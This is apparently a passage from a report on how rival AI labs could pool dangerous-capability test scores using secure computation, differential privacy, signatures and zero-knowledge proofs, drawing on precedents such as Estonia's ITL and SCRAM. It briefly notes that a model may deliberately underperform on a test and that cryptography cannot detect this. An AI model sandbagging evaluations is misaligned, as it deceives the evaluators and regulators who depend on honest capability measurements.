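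In *Poster: Secure and Differentially Private kth Ranked Element*, Chandran, Lehwalder and colleagues (2023) add noise to the counts in a binary search to hide them from the party that coordinates it. In tests with ten parties and 10,000 values, the minimum stayed accurate at every noise level, but large amounts of noise made the median less accurate. The counts are nearly balanced around the median, so a small error can send the search in the wrong direction. In the five labs' first round, two scores were below the guess of 512 and three were above it, so an error of one would have reversed that step.

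Repeated publication weakens any of these guarantees, because the privacy parameters add up. For a lab whose score stays the same, four quarterly medians with ε = 1 each give a total of ε = 4, which means the lab's score can change the probability of a given set of published medians by a factor of up to about 55. Adding noise without tracking this total can protect the lab even less. *Even Data Bases That Lie Can Be Compromised* (Demillo, Dobkin and Lipton, 1978) showed this for a database that sometimes gives false answers to a series of questions.

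### Publishing something less precise

The labs can protect themselves better by publishing a less informative statistic. The simplest is a yes or no to whether any lab scored above a danger threshold. With a threshold of 600, the answer is yes. A, B and C learn that at least one rival scored above 600, while D and E learn nothing, because each already knows its own score is above 600. If the answer were no, everyone would learn that all five labs scored at or below the threshold, which the labs would probably be glad to announce.

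A lab above the threshold can learn about the others by misreporting its own result. If D falsely claims to be below 600 and the answer is still yes, D knows that another lab is above 600. If E were the only lab above 600 and made the same false claim, the answer would be no. E would learn that it was alone, and the public would be wrongly told that no lab was above 600.

Publishing the number of labs above the threshold avoids the probing problem. Each lab enters a 1 or a 0 and the count is the sum, so a lab that lies can learn nothing it couldn't have learned honestly. The labs could compute the count with the same simple secret sharing the three firms used for their total. Here the count is two, so D and E each learn that exactly one rival is above 600, and the others learn that two are. If each lab is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, the count reveals on average about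 0.17 bits about each lab's position.

Some counts reveal much more than average. A count of zero or five reveals which side of the threshold every lab is on. If the count is one, the lab above the threshold learns that it is alone there, and the public will suspect whichever company has the strongest models.

The labs would also have to choose one threshold in advance and keep it. *Statistical Privacy* (2025) explains that such counts at different thresholds build up a histogram, from which anyone can work out the median as precisely as they like. Counts at 512, 768, 640 and the other guesses from the binary search would reveal the median of 520.

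The labs could divide the scale into four bands of 256 points and each enter only the number of its band. The published median would still give some idea of the typical score. A and B would enter the band from 256 to 511, and C, D and E would enter the band from 512 to 767, which would also be the median. A binary search over four bands takes at most three rounds, and it is safe here because the labs never enter their exact scores. C could still probe, but it would learn only the bands of the two middle scores.

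Rounding removes little useful information for the public, because the last digits of 520 are well within the margin of error. Those digits could make C's model much easier to identify, though, if the same number appeared in a leaked slide or a court filing.

| What the labs publish | In the example | What it reveals | What a false entry can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact median | 520 | One lab's exact score | Either middle score of the other labs |
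| Differentially private median (ε = 1) | A random value, half the time beyond the lowest or highest score | Very little, even about the true median | Very little |
| Band of the median | 512–767 | One lab's score to within 256 points | The band of either middle score |
| Number of labs above 600 | 2 | Every lab's position if the count is 0 or 5 | Nothing extra |
| Whether any lab is above 600 | Yes | That all labs are at or below 600, if the answer is no | Whether a lab above 600 is alone there |

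For a regulator worried about dangerous models, the count is probably the best of these options. It is more useful than the median, it is exact, and a lab learns nothing by lying about its score. But the count is only as reliable as the test. D's score of 610 is so close to the threshold of 600 that a second test could easily put D below it and reduce the count to one.

Bands and counts can both reveal more than intended when the labs repeat the computation after a small change. If the labs moved the edges of the bands, so that the median fell between 512 and 767 one year and between 400 and 599 the next, anyone who knew that the scores had stayed the same could tell that the median was between 512 and 599. If C were the only lab to release a new model between two runs, and the count rose from two to three, everyone would know that C's new model had passed the threshold. The labs could avoid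 this by running the computation on fixed dates, far enough apart for several labs to replace their models in between.

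## Whether labs would enter true scores

A published count or median is no better than the numbers the labs enter. Even a protocol that withstands malicious parties accepts a false score, because the ideal trusted party would accept it too. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, point out that the only thing an attacker can do in that ideal setting is choose inputs.

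A lab can still enter a false score, but a secure protocol, by definition, prevents it from basing that score on other labs' encrypted scores. With some encryption schemes, a bidder in a sealed auction could turn a rival's encrypted bid of $100 into a valid encrypted bid of $101 without reading it. A secure protocol prevents this, so lab D cannot enter "ten points less than C" without knowing C's score.

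*Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis* (Kantarcioglu and Jiang, 2013) accepts that competitors cannot verify each other's private inputs and looks for calculations in which telling the truth is each party's best choice. Whether the median is one of these calculations depends on what the labs want.

### How far a false score can move the result

When D entered 384 instead of 610, the median fell from 520 to 455. Entering 0 would have had the same effect, because B's 455 would still have been in the middle. A lab that enters a false score can only move the median away from its true score. A, which is below the median, could raise it to 610 by entering 1023 but could not lower it. Only C, whose score is the median, can move it in either direction.

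This table gives the lowest and highest results that liars could produce if the labs best placed to do so lied:

| | Median | Mean | Maximum | Labs above 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 520 | 546 | 733 | 2 |
| One liar | 455–610 | 399–668 | 610–1023 | 1–3 |
| Two liars | 412–733 | 277–782 | 520–1023 | 0–4 |
| Three liars | 0–1023 | 173–882 | 455–1023 | 0–5 |

One lab entering a false score can move the median only as far as the next score on either side. In this example, that shift is smaller than the margin of error on C's score (roughly 420 to 620). Three labs are a majority, so they can set the median to any number by all entering it. The mean is slightly more reliable in that case.

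Any lab can raise the maximum to as much as 1023 by entering a false score, but only E, which has the highest true score, can lower it. E also has the most to hide, so a regulator who wants to know about the most capable model depends on E's honesty. The median is no substitute because it doesn't reflect how far E's score is above the middle.

These limits also assume that most labs are honest. Labs in the same industry may share a reason to lie, even without conspiring. If each of the five entered a score 20% too low, the median would fall to 416, lower than any single lab could bring it by lying.

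### When a lie costs the liar the answer

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, studied parties who send their inputs to a trusted centre, which computes a function and announces the result. Each party wants above all to learn the correct result, and secondarily wants the others not to learn it. Their example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each wants the whole sequence to publish it, and would prefer to be the only author.

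A function is *non-cooperatively computable* if honesty is an equilibrium for such parties, meaning that when everyone else tells the truth, no party can mislead the others without risking a wrong answer itself.

Sums fail this test. When firm R entered 4 instead of 9, the total came out as 12. R can add back the missing 5 to get the true total of 17, while P and Q believe it is 12. The mean fails for the same reason, and so does the number of labs above 600. D can falsely report that it is below the threshold, see a count of one, and add itself to get the true count of two.

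Asking whether any lab is above 600 fails in another way. D already knows the answer is yes, so it can safely answer no. If E did the same, both labs would know that the answer given to the public was wrong.

Shoham and Tennenholtz call a function *reversible* if some party can lie and still always work out the true answer, and *dominated* if some party may hold an input that determines the answer whatever the others enter. For functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, they prove that honesty is an equilibrium exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated. A majority vote among three or more parties meets this condition. They also state, without giving the proof, that honesty is an equilibrium for every order statistic between the minimum and maximum if the inputs are independent, but not for the minimum or maximum themselves.

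The median passes because a lab that misleads the others with a false score may no longer be able to work out the true median itself. For example, D enters 384 instead of its true score of 610 and sees a published median of 455. It can work out that the true median is somewhere from 455 to 610, but the exact value depends on a rival's score that D cannot see.

However, this penalty is mild. When a lie changes the median, the true median is between the published one and the liar's real score, so the liar's uncertainty is never larger than the amount it lied by. If C entered 490 instead of 520, the published median would be 490, and C would know that the true one was between 490 and 520. That 30-point range hardly matters when the scores are uncertain by 100 points.

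Labs that use similar methods tend to get similar results, so real scores are not independent, and a liar can use its own score and public benchmarks to guess its rivals' scores better. For yes-or-no functions, Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that such correlation does not change which functions pass their test for whether participants would enter true inputs, as long as every combination of inputs remains possible. A lab that could repeat the computation with different false scores would not need to guess, because it could find the two middle scores among its rivals.

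The centre can also pay the parties. Shoham and Tennenholtz say that with small subsidies, parties would enter their true values even when computing the maximum or minimum. Small subsidies are enough because the theory assumes that every party values any amount of money more than keeping the others ignorant. Companies with billions in revenue are unlikely to fit that assumption.

McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, added two more motives: keeping one's own input private and discovering others' inputs. They worked through all 24 ways of ranking the four motives, for yes-or-no functions with independent inputs. If the parties care more about keeping others ignorant than about learning the result, no function works.

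If labs care more about privacy than about learning the result, the function must pass an extra test. In the looser version, no lab may ever become certain of another's input. A median of five scores would pass, because lab A learns that some rival scored 520 but not which one. In the stricter version, a lab's beliefs about another's input may not change at all, and the median fails.

### When labs care about the published number

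None of these four motives includes wanting the published median to be high or low, which may well be what the labs care about most. A lab that knows its own score and follows public benchmarks already has a fair idea of where the industry stands, so it would lose little by not learning the exact median. But a high median could lead to new regulation for every lab. Some labs might welcome that and exaggerate their scores, while others would understate theirs.

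Economists have studied parties who care about the outcome itself. The best-known result about medians, from Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), concerns votes on a single number. The voters have *single-peaked* preferences, meaning that each has one favourite value and, of any two values on the same side of it, prefers the closer one.

Suppose the five labs were voting on a danger threshold, and their preferred values were 412, 455, 520, 610 and 733. If each voted for its preferred value, the median would be 520. D, which prefers 610, would like a higher result, but raising its vote to 1023 would leave the median at 520, and voting below 520 would lower it. D can therefore do no better than vote for 610. If the labs used the mean instead, D could get exactly 610 by voting 930.

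Moulin shows which rules have this property when voters report only their favourites. If a rule must also treat all voters equally and never pick a result when there is another that every voter prefers, it has to take the median of the real votes and some fixed extra votes. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) extends the theorem to any set of possible values on a line, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 1023. With five voters, the rule adds four fixed votes. Two at 0 and two at 1023 give the ordinary median, while four at 1023 give the maximum, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the median to the maximum.

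Moulin's theorem also does not make labs report true test scores, because it concerns voters who report the outcome they prefer. If lab C wanted the published median to be 300, its best entry would be 300, whatever its model had scored. If all five labs reasoned this way, the protocol would compute the median of their preferred results. The theorem could help the labs choose a threshold or a token budget for the test, but they would need some other reason to enter true scores.

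### Honest scores that measure different things

The median can also be wrong even if no lab lies. Suppose E tests the public version of its model, which refuses most dangerous requests, while the other labs test versions without safeguards. E might then score 200 instead of 733, and the median would fall to 455, just as it did when D lied.

The number of attempts matters too. If C ran the test ten times, with 100 fresh questions each time, its lowest score would average about 80 points below its usual one. C could then enter 441, a score its model had earned, and the median would again be 455.

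The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its report on third-party assessments that a lack of technical standards makes capability test results hard to compare. When outside assessors repeat a developer's tests, they sometimes find that small changes to the prompts have a surprisingly large effect, or that the scoring method is biased. Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, can also change the result.

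One badly measured score has little effect on a median, but an error that all the labs share can shift it. If every lab gave its model too few tokens, all five scores would be too low. If all of them built better tools for their models the next year, the median would rise even if the models had not changed. A regulator tracking the median could mistake this rise for a large improvement in the models themselves.

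A common test protocol, with the shared tasks, scoring and budget that OpenAI recommends, would remove many of these differences. It would also have to specify the prompts, the model version, whether safeguards are on, the number of runs and how to combine the results.

For dangerous capabilities, the labs should probably enter the best result from several agreed set-ups, because one set of tools may suit C's model better than E's. Somebody still has to check that the labs followed the protocol. The Forum says that repeating a test faithfully may require a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure, which are often hard to get.

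A model that deliberately does badly on a test is harder to deal with. The lab may follow every rule and enter the score it measured, and an outsider who repeated the test would get the same low result. None of the cryptographic methods below can solve this, because the model did give those answers.

### Scores signed by an outside evaluator

Labs would find it much harder to invent a score if the protocol accepted only scores that an outside evaluator had signed. *Compute, but Verify* (Dutta, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) adds such a check to protocols based on secret sharing. The parties verify the signatures alongside the secure computation, because verifying them inside it is slow.

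Their method builds on a proof that somebody knows a secret exponent. With powers of 5 modulo 23, suppose everyone knows the number 8, and a lab wants to show that it knows the exponent behind it, which is 6. The proof takes four steps:

1. The lab picks a random number, 3, and sends 5³, which leaves 10.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 2.
3. The lab answers with 3 + 2 × 6 = 15.
4. The checker confirms that 5¹⁵ and 10 × 8² leave the same remainder, which is 19.

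The answer of 15 does not give away the 6, because the checker does not know the 3.

Checking a signature means checking an equation of this kind, in which the signed score is one of the secrets. The lab has already split its score into shares for the main computation, and each participant answers the challenge for the share it holds. Together, the answers prove that the shared score has a valid signature. Since the proof and the computation use the same shares, D cannot get a signature on 610 and then enter 384. The method uses an error-correcting code so that a few dishonest participants cannot make an honest score fail the check.

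In a test with five parties and datasets of 100 rows and 10 columns, the computation took 26 seconds, and the signature check added 0.64 seconds and 28 kilobytes of messages. With 500 rows, checking the signatures inside the computation increased the running time from 125 to 1,369 seconds, while the faster method added only 6.2 seconds. For five scores, the overhead would be negligible.

The method assumes an honest majority, which is a weak guarantee for labs that own shares in each other. Labs that wanted protection against all the others could check the signatures inside a dishonest-majority protocol. That would be slower, but probably still practical for five short inputs.

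The evaluator would have to sign the model version, the test conditions and the date along with the score, or E could enter last year's signed score. Even then, the signature would prove only what the evaluator saw. If E gave the evaluator a weaker model than its best one, the signature would be valid but the score would still mislead the public.

### Commitments that an auditor can open later

Labs could also enter their own scores and let an auditor check them afterwards. Each lab would commit to its score, its test transcripts and the exact model it tested, using the same kind of sealed record that guards against probing. The auditor would then pick a lab at random and open its record in private.

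If the auditor checked one of the five labs each time, a liar would escape four times out of five. The penalty would therefore have to be more than five times what the lab gained by lying, even if the audit always exposed a false score.

An audit would not always catch a false score. If the auditor repeated D's test with 100 fresh questions, the two results could differ by up to about 140 points by chance. The auditor would notice if D had entered 384 instead of 610, but not if D had lied by 50 points. With 10,000 questions, the difference due to chance would shrink to about 14 points.

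The auditor could check the transcripts instead, but a dishonest lab might have forged them before committing to them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to spot-check whether an answer came from the model the lab committed to. The lab commits to all the intermediate values the model computes to produce the answer, then reveals those along a path through the network so the checker can verify that part of the calculation.

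Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12. zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole calculation, needed 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B, a small open model. The faster method has to reveal the model weights along the path. Labs might agree to show those weights to an auditor bound by contract, but not to a rival.

### Proving a score without showing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with secret weights had reached a stated benchmark result on public questions. A lab could in principle keep the score secret too, by proving only that its sealed score was earned by the model it committed to.

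Proving time varies widely between systems. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of 16 tokens on an ordinary processor with 32 threads took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, both tiny models by current standards. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. Such a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents.

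At those rates, proving a test of 100 questions with 4,096 tokens each would cost $6.40. The UK institute's simulated network attacks used up to 100 million tokens, and proving that many would cost about $1,600 and take one graphics processor 26 days. Proofs for larger models would cost more, but a frontier lab could probably afford them.

Keeping a closed model's weights secret is harder with Sable, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and 100 million tokens would take more than 24,000. Sable therefore suits open models.

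Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. According to Solberg, it handles a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip. But it works on windows of 1,024 tokens, which are too short to hold the long transcripts of an AI agent at work. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

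Both systems also require a modified model. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of operations, so Sable and FlashProve replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original 86% of the time. Its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The differences could matter more in long tasks, where one changed token can alter the tokens that follow.

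For now, zero-knowledge proofs suit question-and-answer tests better than the agent tests that produce some of the most worrying results. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing zero-knowledge systems for language models prove only a single run of the model, while an agent alternates between running the model and using outside tools. A lab could prove that its model wrote a certain command, but not that the transcript records the simulated network's actual response.

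A proof also doesn't show that the lab chose the right model. D could commit to a weakened copy and produce a valid proof of its low score. If the model is released, customers could expose the switch by demanding proofs that their answers came from the same committed weights. An unreleased model has no customers to check it, and secret scores matter most for unreleased models.

### If an evaluator already sees every score

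Of these remedies, a signature from an outside evaluator is the most practical today, but it undermines the reason for the protocol. An evaluator that tested all five labs would know all five scores and could compute the median itself, making it the trusted party that the cryptography was supposed to replace. The labs could still use secure computation to combine the signed scores, but this would hide nothing from the evaluator. If they trust it to keep the scores secret, it would be simpler to let it publish the median.

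Secure computation becomes useful again when no single evaluator tests every lab's model. An American lab might refuse to let a foreign government's institute examine its unreleased model, and a Chinese lab might refuse an American evaluator. Suppose one evaluator tested labs A and B, a second tested C, and a third tested D and E. The three evaluators could run the median protocol, each entering the scores it measured. The protocol's binary search already allows parties to hold different numbers of values.

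No evaluator would see all five scores, and no lab could enter a false one. The first evaluator would know as much as A and B would if they conspired, so it could infer that the lowest score among C, D and E was 520. Labs that could not accept this inference would need a test that produced a signed score without showing it to anyone, for example by running inside a secure enclave.

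## What happened when rival organisations pooled figures this way

Several groups of competing organisations have tried to pool confidential figures with secure computation. The closest precedent for AI labs comes from Estonia, where rival IT companies sorted their financial figures in 2011 without showing them to each other. The system worked, but their trade association stopped using it after two rounds because its board no longer felt it needed the extra privacy.

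### The Taulbee salary survey

The Computing Research Association (CRA) runs the Taulbee Survey, which collects salaries and other data from about 200 computer science departments every year. The CRA wanted full salary breakdowns to publish better statistics. According to Stanford's *Privacy-preserving Taulbee Survey*, some universities, particularly the top private ones, had qualms about disclosing individual salaries.

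Feigenbaum, Pinkas and colleagues (2004) built a prototype that would keep the salaries secret. They could not ask 200 departments to run a protocol together, because some would respond late and others never. The number of salaries to compute over would also be unknown until CRA stopped collecting them, and by then most respondents would be offline. Each department would therefore only have to split its figures into shares and send them to two servers. The servers would process the shares with Yao's scrambled circuits and reveal only the statistics.

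Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson write in *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis* that the prototype never ran on real data. A year after presenting the prototype, Feigenbaum, Pinkas and colleagues (2005) wrote a white paper to explain why its first intended users had not adopted it.

Feigenbaum and colleagues had already identified one major obstacle to such systems in 2004. Organisers cannot check the plausibility of entries they cannot see. In an ordinary survey, if a department types 1,200,000 instead of 120,000, the organiser can ring up and ask. The researchers found a partial remedy for the Taulbee Survey, but no plausibility check would catch a believable false entry such as lab D's 384.

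### Estonian IT companies

The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications (ITL) has more than 60 member companies. They wanted to compare themselves with the rest of their industry twice a year, because the official figures were about half a year old when published. ITL first planned to collect members' figures itself, remove the company names and sort each column separately, which makes it harder to recognise a company from its combination of revenue, staff numbers and profit. But ITL's board, made up of the heads of competing companies, would still have had access to everything. According to Cybernetica's *In Depth Industry Market Analysis and Reports using Sharemind Technologies*, most members wanted some form of anonymity so that larger companies could not abuse smaller ones' data.

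Cybernetica, an Estonian company that makes secure computation software, offered an alternative. Each member filled in a web form, and the browser split every figure into three random-looking shares and sent one to each of three servers, owned by Cybernetica, Microlink and Zone Media. All three companies were ITL members with their own figures in the system, so they had a reason not to collude. The servers jointly sorted the hidden figures and then revealed the sorted lists. The protocol protected the inputs as long as all three servers followed the rules and no two pooled their shares.

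In practice, the secrecy of the inputs depended on one person. The three companies provided their servers for free and wanted little maintenance work, so a single administrator set up all three servers and ran the computations. Talviste (2015) acknowledges in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* that this administrator could have reconstructed the original figures. Bogdanov and colleagues recommend that each host maintain its own server in future.

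Getting companies to respond took much longer than computing the result. Talviste (2011), in *Deploying secure multiparty computation for joint data analysis*, describes the first round, for which ITL invited 29 companies. The forms opened on 9 February 2011. By the end of the month, only seven companies had completed the form for the whole of 2010, and four the form for its second half. ITL extended the deadline and later reopened the forms for another week. In the end, 18 companies took part, of which 17 completed the full-year form, 12 the half-year form and 11 both. Members received their reports on 28 April.

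ITL also dropped a planned question about profits. Many companies had made unusually low profits during the economic crisis, and ITL feared that the question would discourage companies from taking part. A voluntary scheme for AI labs could face the same pressure to drop the tests with the most worrying results.

Nobody audited the figures. The web form checked that they were whole numbers, rejected negative values for everything except profit, and asked users to confirm their entries. After ITL published the lists, one company recognised five of its six figures but could not find its labour costs. The organisers confirmed that all three servers held a record from that company, but they could not look up the number it had entered. Talviste concluded that the company's representative had probably forgotten the number. The organisers planned to let users save a copy of their entries, which would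 help only the company itself check its figures.

The lists revealed every exact value, without names, rather than just the median. For the five AI labs, this would mean publishing 412, 455, 520, 610 and 733. ITL's board also asked how the figures had changed between the two periods. For the 11 companies that had completed both forms, the servers sorted one period's figures and kept each company's figure for the other period beside it. Anyone who recognised a company in one column could read its figure in the other.

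The companies had to accept this exposure for only a few months, because the official figures would become public about half a year later. A reader could then probably match many of the values in ITL's lists to company names, except where an audit had changed the figures. An AI lab might want to hide an unreleased model's score for longer, and there would be no public accounts to check it against later.

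During the second round, 12 companies answered a survey about the system. About half said they had submitted their data because of the security measures, and most were willing to provide further figures, such as average salaries. Bogdanov and colleagues described the system as in continuous use, but Talviste later reported that ITL used it only twice, both times in 2011, before switching to a more open method. The secrecy may have mattered most at the start, when companies did not yet know whether sharing their figures would hurt them.

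### Boston's wage gap

Employers in Greater Boston used secure computation to measure pay differences by gender and race. *Cryptographically Secure Data Analysis for Social Good* (Varia, 2018) describes the web application Boston University built for them, which analysed the salaries of 112,600 employees.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council received the results. According to a description quoted in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, wage data never left the company it came from. The system computed disguised averages for each demographic group and combined them across all the companies. The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that the study could therefore report average wages for men and women without showing which firms had pay gaps. In a pool this large, an average also reveals little about any one employer.

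The designers had more trouble making the system usable than with the cryptography, because participants had to understand and use it without technical training. Designers of secure protocols usually ignore this difficulty. The team came to favour a design in which one central provider passes messages between the participants, who need only a web browser. AI labs have plenty of engineers, but the lawyers and executives who would have to approve the release of a score may also need a system that non-specialists can understand and use.

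The payroll data stayed with the employers, so no outsider could check their entries against it. An employer with a large pay gap has a reason to understate it. One false entry would barely change an average over 112,600 people unless it came from a very large employer, but one false score could lower the five labs' mean by 147 points.

### Seven companies' losses from cyberattacks

The group closest in size to the AI labs was seven large companies that pooled data on cyberattacks. They averaged 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue. According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, companies often keep such attacks quiet to protect their reputations and keep competitors from learning about their security. AI labs have similar reasons for withholding test results.

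The companies used an MIT platform called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement), which de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020) presented in *SCRAM*. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* reports that SCRAM's designers wanted to avoid the usual trusted third party because hackers could break into it. The companies submitted encrypted data on 50 security incidents, including which of nearly 200 standard precautions had failed. The system combined the data, and each company then used its own secret key to help decrypt only the result.

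*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes that SCRAM, a simple prototype, could only count and add, and that the organisers had to choose the statistics in advance. Staff entered the data by hand on computers with no network connection, and a central body combined the keys and the data. Even with only seven participants and all this manual work, one company submitted its data in the wrong format, which affected the quality of the analysis.

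In the pooled results, three kinds of failure had each cost the group more than $1 million: failing to stop malware, allowing communication through unauthorised ports (the numbered channels through which a computer exchanges data), and managing security logs badly. The losses from ports were odd, because every company said it blocked unauthorised ones. Daniel Weitzner, one of the researchers, concluded that losses can occur even when a defence is well developed. Some companies may also have overstated how well they had set up this defence. The pooled figures could not settle this because they did not show which company had reported what.

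Small groups also limit what the platform can safely publish. If only one company had lost money through a particular failure, the published total for that failure would be that company's loss. *Advancing SCRAM* (Magrefty, 2024), a later thesis on strengthening SCRAM's privacy, notes that existing privacy techniques fall short for small datasets.

The researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies so they could estimate what each kind of failure costs. They reached a group of that size with local governments instead. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) presents results from 84 contributors and shows how one municipality could use pooled figures. In the example, a municipality has a 1.6% chance of an incident each year and an incident causes an average loss of $157,688, so the expected loss is $2,523 a year. A municipality whose security is 30% worse than average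 would have an expected loss 4.75 times as high, or about $12,000 a year.

The contributors rated the maturity of their own defences, perhaps too favourably. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had an adoption score of 72 out of 100 in the SCRAM survey but 24 in an insurance survey the following year. Staff training scored 78 and 35 respectively. Weitzner warns that the two surveys used different methods and are not directly comparable, but the gaps are large enough to make an outside check worthwhile.

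### What SAP's business customers required

SAP, a German software company, already offered a benchmarking service in which a trusted third party collected companies' figures and calculated the statistics. Becher, Beck and Strufe (2018), in *An Enhanced Approach to Cloud-based Privacy-preserving Benchmarking*, designed an encrypted version for product costs, such as the time a carmaker needs to assemble an engine. They used the existing service as the minimum standard:

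- It had to calculate the mean, the bottom and top quartiles, and the "best-in-class" figure, which is the average of the top quarter.
- It had to handle groups of up to 300 companies.
- A benchmark could take up to 24 hours, since the existing service ran each one on fixed dates, at least once every six or seven months.
- Companies had to remain anonymous to each other, and all had to receive the same correct result.

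These customers wanted ranked values and were in no hurry, much like the AI labs. But statistics that are fairly safe for 300 companies would expose individual figures in a group of five. The SAP prototype can also calculate the median and the maximum. For the five labs, it would give a bottom quartile of 455, a median of 520, a top quartile of 610 and a maximum of 733, which are the exact scores of four labs. The mean of 546 implies a total of 2,730, and subtracting those four scores leaves A's 412.

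The prototype builds on an earlier protocol by Florian Kerschbaum that finds ranked values through a single cloud server:

1. Each company sends the server its figure in encrypted form.
2. For each figure, the server calculates the encrypted differences from all the others. It multiplies each difference by a random positive number and adds a much smaller random number, which hides its size but keeps its sign.
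3. The server sends each company the differences for one figure, without saying whose it is. The company decrypts them and counts the positive ones. For C's 520, two of the four are positive, so the figure ranks third.
4. Through oblivious transfer, the company receives an encrypted copy of that figure if it has the wanted rank, and an encrypted zero otherwise. The server has added a random number to both, and does not learn which one the company took.
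5. The companies re-encrypt what they received and send it back. The server adds everything up and removes its random numbers, which leaves an encryption of the wanted figure.

The companies then help the server decrypt the result. The server sees it first and can round it before passing it on. The server must also prove that it sent every company the same encrypted result. It does this by returning a short code computed from all the companies' replies, which each company can check.

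This design would be too weak for AI labs because all the companies hold the same decryption key. The server has the encrypted figures but no key, so the server and one dishonest company could together read everything. *Efficient Cloud-based Secret Shuffling via Homomorphic Encryption* (Becher and Strufe, 2020), which presents a related protocol, assumes that no company colludes with the server, arguing that businesses have financial and legal reasons to follow the rules. *Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element in a Star Network*, whose lead author worked at SAP, avoids this weakness in its threshold versions by splitting the key.

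Becher and colleagues also assume that companies will enter true figures, because they need correct results to make business decisions. That assumption is reasonable when a carmaker wants to know whether its assembly line is slow and only the participants see the benchmark, but much less so when the figure goes to regulators and newspapers.

The encrypted system was a prototype, while the service that SAP's customers already used relied on a trusted third party. Two years later, Becher and Strufe still described using such a third party as the typical way to run a benchmark. Most companies apparently accepted a neutral firm with a good reputation, despite the risk of a data breach.

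### When a false entry costs money

In 2008, Danish farmers trading contracts to grow sugar beet had a stronger reason to enter true figures. Each of the 1,229 bidders could state how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices. The system then had to find the price at which supply matched demand without revealing how much any one farmer could produce.

According to Talviste, the sugar company Danisco, the growers' association and a research project each ran one of the three servers. Danisco and the growers were on opposite sides of the trade, so they had good reason not to collude. The system used a binary search, much like the multiparty median protocol, and needed about 12 secure comparisons. The computation took about half an hour, mostly to decrypt the bids. The growers used the system again in later years.

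A farmer who entered a false bid risked having to trade at a price he did not want, but Lab D would run no such risk by entering 384 instead of 610. A later Danish electricity auction, Energiauktion.dk, placed its computing parties in Amazon's cloud, which would be a poor arrangement for AI labs because of their ties to cloud companies.

### How close these cases come to the AI labs

| Case | Contributors | Who ran the computation | Checks on inputs | What it released | Outcome |
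|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taulbee | About 200 departments (planned) | Two servers | Partial plausibility checks | Salary statistics (planned) | Never ran on real data |
| Estonia | 17 and 12 companies in the first round | Three members' servers, with one administrator | Format only | Full sorted lists | Two rounds, then a more open method |
| Boston | Employers of 112,600 people | A Boston University web application | No outside access to payrolls | Average pay by group | Measured pay gaps by gender and race |
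| SCRAM | 7 companies | A central body, with keys held by each company | Self-reported data, one formatting error | Counts and sums | Later survey with 84 contributors |
| SAP | Up to 300 companies (required) | One cloud server | Assumed honest | Quartiles, median, mean and others | Prototype |
| Danish auction | 1,229 bidders | Buyer, growers and a research project | False bids could cost money | One price | Repeated in later years |

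Competitors can clearly organise a computation of this kind. The Estonian companies and SCRAM's seven firms submitted figures that they would not have shown each other, and about half of the Estonian companies surveyed did so because of the security measures. The cases are much weaker precedents for releasing an exact median of five scores. Estonia is the best precedent for releasing ranked values, but its groups were two to three times as large as the labs' group, and its figures soon became public. SCRAM's group was almost as small as the labs', but it released only counts and sums.

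An AI lab might also gain more by hiding a dangerous capability than a software company does by misleading its trade association about training costs. The Estonian project and SCRAM relied on self-reported figures, and even there the organisers had to deal with a missing number and a badly formatted file. Competition law limits how rivals may exchange business figures, so the labs could not simply copy ITL's use of sorted lists.

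SCRAM is the safest example for the labs to copy. They could publish only a count, such as the number of models above a danger threshold, and require every lab's key to decrypt it. Before anyone entered a real score, they could do a trial run with made-up scores that all of them could inspect, to catch formatting mistakes.

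## What pilots with AI developers have done

No group of AI developers appears to have computed a pooled statistic under encryption, but developers have tried two things that come close. Four developers gave confidential information to the same evaluator, METR, which published one report on all of them. Google has also let outsiders test one of its models inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read.

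### Four rivals and one evaluator

METR's pilot exercise covered the four weeks from 16 February 2026 and dealt with the risks of the AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR describes a process with four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. It also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
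2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could remove details or make them anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment on the draft, but had no right to approve the report.

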